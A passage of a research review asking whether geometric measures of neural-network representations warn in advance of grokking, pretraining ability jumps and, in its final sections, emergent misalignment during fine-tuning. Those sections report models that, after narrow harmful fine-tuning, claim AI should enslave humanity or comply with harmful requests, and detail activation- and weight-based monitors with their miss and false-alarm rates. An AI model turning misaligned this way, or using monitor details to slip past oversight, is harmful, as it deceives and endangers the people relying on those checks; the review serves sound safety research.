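This is good evidence that penalizing activations can change when a network generalizes, but it doesn't show that low rank was responsible. With the penalty, grokking took about 7,000 steps whether k was 16 or 64, in a layer of 128 coordinates. Stricter limits of 8 or fewer directions made grokking slower on average and much more erratic. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 without the penalty also cut the average to 27,200 steps. The baseline was therefore unusually slow partly because its regularization was weak, and the penalty may have helped by adding more.

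The gap between collapse and grokking was also much shorter under the penalty. In the unpenalized runs, the network took another 264,000 steps to generalize after the participation ratio halved. Under the penalty, it took only 2,200 to 3,000 steps, roughly a hundredth as long. If the halving had triggered generalization, the wait should have been similar in both cases. A developer who had calibrated an alarm on one set of runs would have badly misjudged when the other would generalize.

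The penalty did harm with other settings. Very strong penalties could prevent grokking. Transformers with 64 coordinates grokked in all five runs without the penalty but in only two of five with it. At 128 coordinates, the penalty reduced the number of runs that grokked from five to one. At both sizes, Kazanskii kept the limit of four directions that had worked best at 32 coordinates. Combining the penalty with GrokFast, which amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient, also failed in all five runs, although each method worked by itself.

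Mehendale and Chopra used a stricter test on weight matrices. They capped a matrix's rank by writing it as the product of two thinner matrices. Because training a product differs from training a single matrix, whatever its rank, they compared each capped network with one that used a full-rank product. Had they compared the capped networks with ordinary ones, low rank would have seemed to speed up grokking. Capping the matrix that feeds the transformer's MLP block at rank 32, 24 or 16 never made grokking start earlier on average, even though the finished solution needs only 13 directions there. Capping the embedding matrix stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. They conclude that compression is a signature of grokking, not its cause. Their result concerns weights, so it doesn't directly contradict Kazanskii's, but Kazanskii has no comparable control, such as a penalty of similar size that shrinks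 all directions equally.

Truong and colleagues tried the opposite intervention. To keep the entropy from falling, they blended each example's activations with 10 per cent of another example's at every step. Grokking came 5,020 steps later on average, and 8,304 steps later when they also kept the size of the weights on its usual path. They take this as evidence that the fall in entropy drives generalization. But if the examples are randomly paired, blending multiplies every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix by the same factor, 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which leaves the entropy unchanged. Blending must therefore have slowed the fall indirectly, by disturbing training, and that disturbance could have delayed generalization even if the entropy played no part. The researchers acknowledge that they did not rule out such side effects.

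Which directions remain in the activations probably matters more than how many. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, imposed different structures on the hidden representations during training. Imposing the task's true structure made grokking up to 2.75 times faster, though the speedup varied across seeds. Networks still grokked with a related structure that had the right periodic features in the wrong combination, but not with a random structure. A follow-up, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), reports that the comparison used exactly matched shuffles of the true structure. A shuffled structure could compress the activations about as much as the true one, and rank would then fall by the same amount in a network about to generalize and in one that never would.

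### How the training recipe changes the signal

LayerNorm rescales each activation vector to a standard mean and spread, and developers routinely build it or a close relative into language models. Truong trained transformers that differed only in whether they had it, and measured how much of the embedding matrix's compression was complete at grokking:

share completed = (starting rank − rank at grokking) / (starting rank − final rank).

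For the invented curve this is 35/54, or 0.65. The share was 0.87 without LayerNorm and 0.25 with it. An alarm set to go off at half of the compression would therefore have gone off before grokking in the network without LayerNorm and after grokking in the network with it. These runs used few seeds and lasted at most 60,000 steps, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is large. Kazanskii's MLP also had LayerNorm, yet the participation ratio of its activations still halved early, so the effect evidently does not extend to every measure of rank.

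Truong looked for the reason but did not find it. Normalization makes a network insensitive to the overall scale of its inputs, which might let it predict correctly before its embeddings have compressed. To test this explanation, Truong set the criteria in advance and trained a version that rescales only the embeddings as they enter the network. Its share was 0.90, close to that of the network without LayerNorm, so scale alone is not the explanation.

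Rank can seem to have settled and then fall again. In some of Truong's MLPs with low weight decay, the rank levelled off at about 22 after grokking. Later the overall size of the weights roughly doubled and the rank collapsed again, to about 4.

In Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs, a tiny constant in the optimizer determined whether the rank fell. AdamW, the optimizer in most of these experiments, divides each update by an estimate of recent gradient size, and adds the constant to avoid dividing by zero. Long after grokking, they took three networks with an average effective rank of 115.1 and continued training them on the same task with different constants. By step 100,000, the average rank was 94.7 with a constant of 10^−9, 104.8 with the usual 10^−8, and 117.8 with 10^−6.

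*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that neither grokking nor low-rank weights occur without enough weight decay. But Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs, trained with a squared-error loss, grokked without any. Raising weight decay from zero to 0.1 barely moved the onset of grokking, from step 12,700 to 13,400, but it shrank the later fall in the first layer's rank from 15 per cent to 0.5 per cent. At the higher setting, an alarm that relied on a fall in rank would have missed grokking.

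### Gradual representations and abrupt accuracy

Rank doesn't measure whether a network could use its representation to answer correctly. Points along a line have a participation ratio of 1, but if their classes alternate, no single linear boundary separates them. Two studies therefore measured how easily the classes can be separated, and their results on timing differ.

*Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry* (Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues, 2024) found that manifold capacity rose rapidly at the same time as grokking in image classification. Manifold capacity measures how many classes a simple readout can separate per available dimension. There was no sharp rise when generalization was not delayed. The neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small update on one example changes the outputs for others, changed from its initial state well before test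 accuracy rose. By this measure, the network had started learning features during the plateau. But the kernel shifts in any network that learns features, so it would need testing as a warning sign on runs that never generalize.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found a more gradual change. They divide a network into an encoder, which produces the last layer of activations, and a readout, the final layer that turns those activations into answers. To judge the encoder, they project the activations onto randomly chosen directions and check whether flat cuts can still separate the classes. The critical dimension is the smallest number of directions for which the cuts separate the classes at least half the time, so a lower value means a better representation.

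They measured it during grokking on modular addition, permutations and parity, with three seeds per setting. Between 5 and 50 per cent of its total fall on test data came before test accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and architecture. On training data the share was 20 to 80 per cent. Meanwhile, the readout was adapting specifically to the training examples. This bias was typically strongest between memorization and the start of grokking, and it faded as the network generalized. Networks that generalized without a delay showed much less of it. In this account, the representation improves steadily, and accuracy jumps because a readout that had relied on memorized detail starts working on unseen examples.

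Part of the difference between the two studies may come from the choice of scale, since capacity is usually defined as the number of classes divided by the critical dimension. If the critical dimension for 100 classes falls from 100 to 80, 60, 40 and 20, capacity rises from 1 to 1.25, 1.67, 2.5 and 5. More than half of the rise in capacity comes in the last step, although the critical dimension falls by 20 every time. The tasks also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to scale without measuring both quantities in the same runs.

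A steady improvement can show that a network on a plateau is still learning, much as Nanda and colleagues' frequency measures did, but it can't show when accuracy will rise, because it has no bend that could trigger an alarm. Measuring the critical dimension or the bias of the readout also requires labels. A linear probe, a new readout trained on the frozen activations, would be a simpler way to test whether the encoder's activations already support better answers than the network gives.

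Chou and colleagues used such a probe on a well-known example of grokking on MNIST, which multiplies the starting weights by more than four and uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Before the apparent grokking, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse while the readout overfitted. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, both the delay in generalization and the decline in the representation disappeared. Tang and colleagues also varied the size of the starting weights when they searched for loops on MNIST, so the slow, noisy changes they saw may partly reflect a training setup that damages representations early on.

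## Geometry across the pretraining of language models

Networks in grokking experiments learn one task from a limited set of repeated examples, whereas a language model learns many abilities at once during pretraining, as it predicts the next token across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of text. A change in the shape of its representation could therefore reflect any of these abilities, or only the settings of the training run.

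### Effective rank falls, rises and falls again

Li and colleagues followed effective rank through the pretraining of two families of openly released models, OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). The loss fell almost steadily, but the rank changed direction twice. The rank first collapsed, and at step 1,000 OLMo-2 7B produced repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt. The rank then grew two- to threefold before declining as variance concentrated in the leading directions. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of another expansion and compression late in its run of about 4 trillion tokens.

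To find out what the models were learning during the expansion, the researchers compared them with a much simpler predictor. It finds the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that also occurs in the training data, and predicts the next token from what followed that stretch there. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, 89 per cent of these stretches were at most five tokens long, so the predictor mostly reflects short phrases. Agreement between its probabilities and those of the Pythia models rose during the expansion, peaked near the end of it, and levelled off or fell slightly during the compression.

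*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) also supports this link between early training and short phrases. Across more than 1,400 checkpoints, the models' predictions first matched the frequencies of single words most closely, then those of two-word sequences, and so on up to five words.

Accuracy on SciQ, the four-option science questions, improved during both the expansion and the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low for longer, then rose suddenly at about the time the agreement with short phrases levelled off, with most of the gain coming during the compression. This is Li and colleagues' closest evidence linking a turn in rank to a sudden gain in a named ability, but they report that the two happened together and give no lead time. Part of the jump could also come from the scoring, if an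 answer earned credit only when every token was right.

Li and colleagues also report that SciQ accuracy and effective rank were negatively correlated across checkpoints, with coefficients between −0.64 and −0.89 in the five Pythia models with at least a billion parameters. This is weak evidence that rank is a useful gauge of ability, because SciQ accuracy rose for most of training and any measure that mostly fell would correlate negatively with it. During the expansion, accuracy and rank rose together, so a developer who took a falling rank as a sign of growing ability would have misread that period. They call their findings "primarily correlational".

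### Why rank might turn without any new ability

The same rise and fall can occur in a model far too simple to have abilities. Li and colleagues analysed a linear network that turns each input into a few features and then into a score for each class, where the classes stand in for tokens. If σ_i is the strength of the i-th direction in the features (a singular value), then under gradient descent

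dσ_i/dt = η g_i σ_i,

where η is the learning rate and g_i measures how hard the current prediction errors push along that direction. Strong directions grow faster than weak ones. Common classes produce more of the errors, so the network learns them first.

In a simulation, the common classes separated early, and the features aligned with the output weights. The features then spread out as the network grew more confident about the common classes, which raised the effective rank. Finally, the rare classes began to separate. The network had fewer features than classes, so it had to reuse existing directions for them. The strongest directions grew most, and the effective rank fell.

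Under this equation, the rank falls only if the errors push harder along the leading direction, as they did in the simulation once the rare classes arrived. If g is the same for two directions of strength 2 and 1, they grow by the same factor, for example to 4 and 2, and their shares of the variance stay at 80 and 20 per cent.

When Li and colleagues made all classes equally common, or gave the network almost as many features as classes, the rank kept rising. With a squared-error loss, it rose and then levelled off. Language models have the conditions that produced the fall, because they train with the cross-entropy loss on a vocabulary much larger than the width of their layers, and some tokens are far more common than others. But the toy network has no attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the current one in a transformer. Li and colleagues also assume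 that learning one example never affects the output on another. The toy network can explain why rank might change direction when a model starts learning rarer tokens, but not why a particular skill appears.

### How much the learning rate explains

Training programs usually raise the learning rate from near zero over the first steps, a period called warm-up, and then lower it gradually. Li and colleagues note that the initial collapse coincides with warm-up. They did not train models with different schedules, so the rising learning rate, learning the most common tokens, or both could have caused the collapse. The toy network goes through an initial alignment phase at a fixed learning rate, which suggests that warm-up isn't essential, but a simulation with a handful of classes can't establish this for a transformer.

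The Pythia models share their training settings and even the order of their data, so we would expect a turn caused by the schedule to come at the same step in every size. The agreement between model sizes therefore doesn't establish the cause either.

The later turn is harder to attribute to the schedule. After warm-up the learning rate only falls, while the rank rises and then falls, so no event in the schedule coincides with the turn. Li and colleagues also list a cosine decay for Pythia and a linear one for OLMo-2, and the rank rose and then fell in both families. The falling learning rate could still affect how fast or how far the rank declines. To test the schedule's effect, a researcher could train the same small model with a short warm-up, a long warm-up, and a constant rate after warm-up, and see which turns in the rank happen earlier or later.

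### A second measurement of the same run

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found a similar pattern in Pythia-1.4B with a different measurement. Li and colleagues had compared the last tokens of many texts. Song and colleagues computed the participation ratio of the tokens within each of 96 long documents and took the median. They left out the first 16 tokens of each document and any tokens with unusually large activations, which can dominate such measures. The ratio dropped sharply, recovered, and fell again late in training. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the entropy formula, the use of last tokens or a few outliers. But Li and colleagues had already measured Pythia-1.4B, so this result adds no evidence from a new training run.

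The level of the ratio would be hard to use as a general alarm. It ended near 27 in the deeper layers of Pythia-1.4B but was typically about 117 in eight newer models. Some of that gap may come from input length, which was at most 2,048 tokens for Pythia and 16,384 for the others.

Song and colleagues also plotted the participation ratio against a measure of how far a document's average activation lies from those of other documents, relative to the spread of its own tokens. The deeper layers stayed within one small region of this plot in all eight newer models, but drifted out of it in most untrained networks. Between steps 256 and 512 of Pythia-1.4B's training, the share of deep-layer measurements inside the region jumped from almost zero to the vast majority, which the researchers interpret as a phase transition.

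The checkpoints do not fully support that interpretation. There is no public checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so a gradual change would look the same as a sudden one. Song and colleagues also did not test any ability at those two checkpoints, so they identified no event that the jump could have warned of. They found that the network was already inside the region at step 0, before any training. Only the way the measurements moved from layer to layer distinguished it from a trained network, so a developer who recorded position alone could have mistaken one for the other.

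### Intrinsic dimension around step 1,000

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) come closer to linking geometry with behaviour in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*. They applied TwoNN to every layer of Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. In all three, intrinsic dimension fell sharply before about step 1,000, and scores on a range of language and reasoning tests began to rise at around that step.

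The dimension may have moved first, but the public checkpoints are too far apart to measure the lead. The nearest are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so the gap could be hundreds of steps or close to none. It is also unclear what the fall would have warned of. It looks like a general feature of early training, because it appeared in ordinary text, in artificial sentences and in sentences with their words shuffled. It also came at about the same step in every model, so it can't distinguish a model that is about to gain an ability from one that isn't.

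Comparing two kinds of text gave a more specific signal. The artificial sentences had 12 slots, such as a nationality, a job or an animal, with 50 possible words for each. In one version the researchers chose every word independently. In the other they chose words in fixed groups of four, which left only three independent choices per sentence. Early in training, the version with more choices had the higher intrinsic dimension, whether or not the words were shuffled. Around step 1,000, the models began to treat meaningful sentences differently from the same words in random order. The difference in dimension between the two versions almost disappeared for shuffled sentences but settled at about 25 for normal ones. The versions differ by only nine independent choices, so TwoNN evidently does not count the choices literally.

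Lee and colleagues place this change at the checkpoint just before test scores rise steeply. This change is a better candidate for a warning than dimension alone, because a shift that affects all text equally would cancel out. They repeated the measurement on five random samples of sentences, which shows that the sampling was reliable but not that events would happen in the same order in another training run.

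The result also depended on the kind of dimension measured. The linear measure was the number of directions needed to hold 99 per cent of the variance. It was in the thousands and grew in proportion to the model's width, while intrinsic dimension was in the tens at every size. In fully trained models, shuffling the words raised the linear measure and lowered intrinsic dimension. Two developers monitoring "dimension" with these different measures could therefore see opposite changes.

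### The closest case of a precursor

The best-known example of dimension changing before an ability appears is older and comes from a different kind of model. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. They trained it from three random seeds on English books and Wikipedia, and analysed the first 300,000 steps.

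Chen and colleagues tracked an internal measure and a behavioural one besides the loss. The internal measure was how well the attention of BERT's heads picked out each word's correct grammatical partner. Attention heads determine which other words the model draws on, and some of BERT's come to specialize in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. The behavioural measure was performance on BLiMP, a test of English grammar made up of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score.

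To date a sudden change in a measurement f, they looked for the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is where the curve bends upwards most sharply. With Δ = 5,000 steps, an observer can calculate this value only 5,000 steps after the bend, and can be sure that no sharper bend will follow only when training is over.

In all three runs, the attention score spiked shortly before BLiMP accuracy began to climb. The loss dropped steeply over the same period, roughly steps 20,000 to 30,000. Warm-up had ended at step 10,000, so it cannot directly explain the timing. Intrinsic dimension, again measured with TwoNN, fell steeply just before the attention score spiked. It then rose until grammatical ability appeared, and declined for most of the remaining steps.

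An early warning needs this order of events, but using it would be difficult. Dimension fell for most of training, so only the steepness of this particular fall set it apart, and nobody had chosen an alarm level in advance. The later rise was more distinctive, but by then the training loss was already dropping steeply, so an engineer watching the loss curve would have noticed a change at about the same time. Only the earlier fall could add to the warning, and three runs that all went through the transition can't show how often such a fall would be a false alarm.

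Chen and colleagues then tested whether grammatical attention was necessary. They added a term to the loss:

new loss = original loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ penalizes this attention and a negative one rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

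| Grammatical attention | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the attention pattern was penalized throughout training, neither the spike in attention nor the sharp rise in BLiMP accuracy clearly appeared. This is good evidence that the pattern contributes to grammatical ability and doesn't merely accompany it. It isn't the only source of that ability, since the penalized models still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing would give 0.5. Rewarding the pattern did not change BLiMP accuracy and made the model worse at everything else.

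The experiment manipulated attention, not dimension, so it doesn't show that the fall in dimension helped cause the change. The penalized models would still be a good test of the signal. If their dimension also fell steeply and rose again, but without the sharp gain in grammar, that would be a false alarm.

Models trained under the penalty had their own sudden drop in loss at around step 6,000, apparently because they found another way to predict words. Removing the penalty during that drop gave worse results than removing it before or after. A signal that only coincides with a transition could therefore still help by showing when not to change the training settings.

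### Single abilities arrive at different times in different runs

The transition looked like a fixed stage of training in BERT, but with only three seeds. The timing of narrower abilities seems less fixed when more runs are compared. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the model sees a sequence ending in 9, then the same sequence without its final 9, and has to predict the missing 9. The researchers recorded the first checkpoint at which 9 was the model's most likely next token.

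The ability appeared at widely different steps in different seeds. Some of the smaller models never gained it, while all ten seeds did at 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models gained it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The same happened on other tasks, such as completing a pattern or working out which of two people a sentence is about to name. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jump, because it appears in a continuous probability.

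Each jump came with a change in attention. In the repetition task, one head began to attend to the previous token and another to the token it needed to copy. Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the checkpoint after it. This recovered most of the ability, so the rest of the network was nearly ready before the jump. A developer could not use this method to forecast a jump, because it requires attention patterns that the model has not yet learned.

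The researchers found the same bottleneck in a one-layer transformer whose correct attention pattern they knew. It had to compute each of 16 output bits from three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in separate jumps. During the one they examined closely, two heads stopped spreading their attention evenly and focused on the correct three inputs. Networks trained from different seeds learned the outputs in different orders. When the researchers gave every head a bias towards the correct inputs, the jumps disappeared and the network learned almost at once.

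Averages over many words are much more predictable. Michaelov and colleagues found that models trained from different seeds went through nearly identical stages of matching longer and longer phrases. They also trained models of three architectures on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities these models gave to individual words correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures.

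This contrast is a problem for alarms based on the whole representation. If effective rank changes direction at about the same step in every seed while an ability appears at widely different steps, then the change in rank cannot be used to predict when the ability will appear. Li and colleagues compared model sizes and families rather than repeated runs, so it is not yet known whether rank is that consistent across seeds. But they found a link between rank and short phrases, which suggests that rank tracks the predictable part of training.

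### Whether one number can register one skill

A single skill might change the effective rank very little. Suppose the activations vary equally in 100 directions, so the effective rank is 100. A new skill that adds one more direction, with the same variance as the others, raises it to 101. The expansion that Li and colleagues observed would raise it to between 200 and 300 in the same period of training, so even a skill that adds a whole direction would be hard to detect.

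Most skills would probably add less than that, because few inputs in a general probe set would use them. A probe set of repeating sequences would strengthen the signal from the repetition skill, but a developer with such a set could just check whether the model answers correctly.

However, representations can carry information about individual skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues followed 91 simple tasks through the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks combined others, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals. The researchers computed one vector for each task by averaging either the activations at the last token of the prompts or the outputs of a few important attention heads. Tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar learning curves.

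They used this to predict the curves of 26 combined tasks. They estimated each task's accuracy at every checkpoint only from the accuracy of the other tasks, giving more weight to those with similar vectors. The squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. When they used only the simple tasks, the average error in accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points, so much of the useful information came from other combined tasks.

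The method can't forecast a task's accuracy, because predicting it at a given checkpoint requires the other tasks' accuracy at that same checkpoint. The vectors also come only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so some version of the model must already have the skill. The squared correlation may overstate how good the predictions are, because it ignores errors in the height of a curve, and any two curves that rise during training will correlate to some extent. For Pythia-410M, the squared correlation was 0.68, although the predicted accuracy was off by almost 20 percentage points on average.

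Loops, dimension and rank do not capture the information in these task vectors. On a probe set for one task, effective rank is calculated after subtracting the average activation, which is the task's vector. Loops and intrinsic dimension depend only on the distances between points, which stay the same if the whole cloud moves. If a skill shifted all the activations for its prompts by the same amount, the vector would therefore change but the three summaries would not.

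Liu and colleagues also found that different models learn the tasks in a similar order. When they counted a task as learned at 80 per cent accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81. That figure is inflated because tasks that a model never learned shared last place, so tasks that were too hard for both models raised the correlation. When they instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the average fell to about 0.5. A similar order is also compatible with random timing. If copying is learned between steps 2,000 and 10,000, and translation between 40,000 and 80,000, copying always comes first even though neither step is predictable.

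Knowing the order in which models learn tasks could still help with monitoring. If a model has just learned a task that usually precedes a more worrying one, a developer could start testing for the second more often. That warning would come from the model's answers and wouldn't require geometry.

### What public checkpoints can and cannot show

Nearly all this evidence depends on checkpoints that other organizations chose to save. Pythia has 154 per run: one at step 0, one at each power of two from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so most neighbouring checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. The sudden improvement in in-context learning that Kendiukhov describes took place between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In Pythia, that would be between about steps 1,200 and 2,400. Only the checkpoint at step 2,000 falls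 in that range, which is not enough to show whether geometry or behaviour changed first.

Researchers often measure only some of the available checkpoints. Song and colleagues used 19 of the 154, and Liu and colleagues used about 20 per model, tens of billions of tokens apart in the longer runs. That is enough to put tasks in a rough order across pretraining, but not to measure a lead of a few hundred steps.

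The shortage of repeated runs is as serious as the wide spacing. Li and colleagues saw the rank collapse, expand and compress in every model they studied, so they had no runs without these changes and could not estimate a false-alarm rate. Most researchers cannot afford to train the large models again with a different seed.

The small Pythia models could help avoid this problem, because ten seeds of each are public and Baherwani and colleagues have already identified when several abilities appear in them. A researcher could compute effective rank and intrinsic dimension at every checkpoint of these runs, then check whether seeds in which the geometry changed early also gained the abilities early. The seeds that never learned to repeat a sequence would serve as controls. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, this test could detect only signals that appear long before an ability does, but the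 abilities appear at such different times that a useful signal should still be detectable.

### Rank after pretraining

Developers usually train a pretrained model further to make it follow instructions, and this later training can raise or lower the effective rank. Li and colleagues measured the effective rank of Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, through three stages of this training. The rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate example answers, and during direct preference optimization, in which it learned from pairs of answers where people had preferred one to the other. It fell steadily in the last stage, when reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answers that a program could verify, such as the solution to a maths problem.

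The researchers connect the fall with less varied answers. On a set of competition maths problems, the model scored higher after reinforcement learning when it had 16 attempts at each problem, but lower when it had 256. To see how that can happen, suppose one model has a 2 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. It will solve 28 per cent of problems within 16 attempts and 99 per cent within 256. A second model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest will score 50 per cent with either number of attempts. Reinforcement learning may have moved the model some way from the first pattern towards the second.

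The evidence linking falling rank to lost variety comes from one model, in which reinforcement learning always followed two stages that had raised the rank. This evidence doesn't show that lower rank caused the loss of variety, or that reinforcement learning would lower the rank of a model that had skipped those stages.

Li and colleagues suggest that a rising rank during supervised fine-tuning reflects memorization of the examples, at some cost to performance on other data. They took checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same set of conversations. Later checkpoints did better on new conversations from that set, but their loss on a different set levelled off or got slightly worse. Both the rank and the amount of text seen had increased over pretraining, so either could explain the result.

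Whether rank rises or falls during fine-tuning is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. Rank rose while Tülu learned to follow ordinary instructions, so a rise during fine-tuning on harmful examples would mean little without a comparison run on harmless ones.

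## Detecting misalignment as it forms during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs are short, so researchers can do many of them, using harmful data in some and harmless data in others, and count false alarms as well as correct warnings. Several groups have done this with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

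### Why researchers use emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned a model only to write insecure code, and it went on to assert that AI should enslave humanity, as Kaplan (2026) recounts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational, so the wider change depended partly on how the examples framed the code.

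Developers worry that training could give a model a goal nobody intended. Researchers have no agreed way to confirm that a model has such a goal, let alone determine when it formed. The closest substitute they have tested is emergent misalignment, because a broad tendency that goes beyond the behavior in the training data appears within a single run, and they can measure it at every checkpoint.

Researchers measure misalignment by how often a model gives bad answers. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), the model answers 72 open-ended questions, such as what it would ask for if it had one wish. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values. Answers below 30 count as misaligned, and the researchers exclude refusals, stray code and incoherent text.

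A model with a goal would pursue the same outcome in different situations, and would try another method if the first was blocked. Separate answers to unconnected questions can't show this. A model that answers badly 20 per cent of the time might have a harmful goal, be imitating the reckless adviser in its training data, or have lost some of its earlier safety training. Kaplan favours the last explanation. The evidence on how far the change spreads is mixed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found no strong sign of spread on a standard test of harmful requests, but Kaplan found that fine-tuning on harmful advice made models more willing to comply with such requests.

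The rate also depends on how the test is set up, such as whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share of harmful examples from 0 to 100 per cent. With reasoning switched on, the answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. With reasoning switched off, the same fine-tuned models gave steadily worse answers as the share rose.

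Kaplan also measured the activations of these models with Nghiem and colleagues' code. The readings changed steadily with the harmful share, even when the answers the models gave after reasoning did not. This is good evidence that activations can reveal a change that an ordinary test misses, but switching off the reasoning also revealed it, without access to activations. Because Kaplan compared separate finished models, the experiment doesn't show how early the readings would warn of a change during training, if at all.

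### Sharp turns in the weights

The first reported sign of an abrupt internal change came from weights. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. In a rank-1 adapter, the correction to a matrix consists of two vectors, a and b. For an input x to that layer, the adapter adds

(a · x) b

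to the output, up to a constant. The vector b is therefore the direction in which the adapter pushes the layer's output, and it can rotate during training.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained an adapter of this kind and found that it rotated sharply during training. They linked the rotation to a transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour. Rao and colleagues describe the measure. If v(t) is one of the adapter's vectors at step t, the measure is the cosine of the angle between

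v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t).

If the vector is moving in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1. The calculation needs the vector from step t + 5, so an observer can detect a turn only five steps after it happens.

Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the finding with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order. They used adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. In the first risky phase, the rank-1 adapter turned sharply around step 200, but they saw no correlation between this turn and the rate of misaligned answers. In later phases, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

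This is a serious problem for using rotation as an alarm, though the failed replication is not conclusive. Rao and colleagues compared the turn in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from the rank-32 run, where the timing could have been different, and they studied only one base model in detail. The repeated peaks are more damaging than the mismatch at step 200, because any alarm sensitive enough to detect the first turn would probably have gone off many times afterwards.

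Their work also shows that the behavioural results in such a comparison can easily mislead. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

Results for the size of the gradient (the adjustment computed from the loss at each step) conflict in a similar way. According to Truong's *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Arnold and Lörch reported in 2025 that the gradient peaks before behaviour changes. Rao and colleagues found only one spike within a training phase, around step 200, and consider it spurious.

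A rotation in the weights may not show up in activations. If a · x is zero for every input in a probe set, b can rotate freely without changing that layer's output on any of those inputs. Hennick and Corlouer's early signal of emergent misalignment came from losses, so it may not show up in activations either.

### Seven directions for seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues tracked activations for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Before any fine-tuning, they gave the model five instructions to display each trait and five to do the opposite, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. This produced 150 activation vectors for the trait and 150 for its opposite, all from one layer at the last token of the input. The trait's direction d is the average vector for the trait minus the average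 vector for its opposite, scaled to length 1.

During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every 10 steps and averaged the resulting activations. The drift along a trait is

(average now − average at the start) · d / length of the starting average.

If the starting average has a length of 50 and has since moved 5 units at an angle of 120° to the harmlessness direction, the drift in harmlessness is 5 × cos 120° / 50 = −0.05. Seven such numbers describe each checkpoint. The prompts cover topics such as neural networks, loneliness and travel without mentioning the traits, and the model doesn't have to write any answers.

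To turn the seven numbers into an alarm, the researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained one for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 624 checkpoints from 48 runs. These runs fine-tuned the models on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with a few harmful requests, or ordinary maths problems. Each forest estimated the rate of misaligned answers from the drift, and the alarm went off when the estimate exceeded 6 per cent. The researchers counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its measured rate was above the same threshold.

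They then tested the alarm on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs with three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with negative associations. The alarm missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8 per cent) and went off at 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0 per cent). When a different language model judged the answers, every run's final checkpoint kept the same dangerous-or-safe label.

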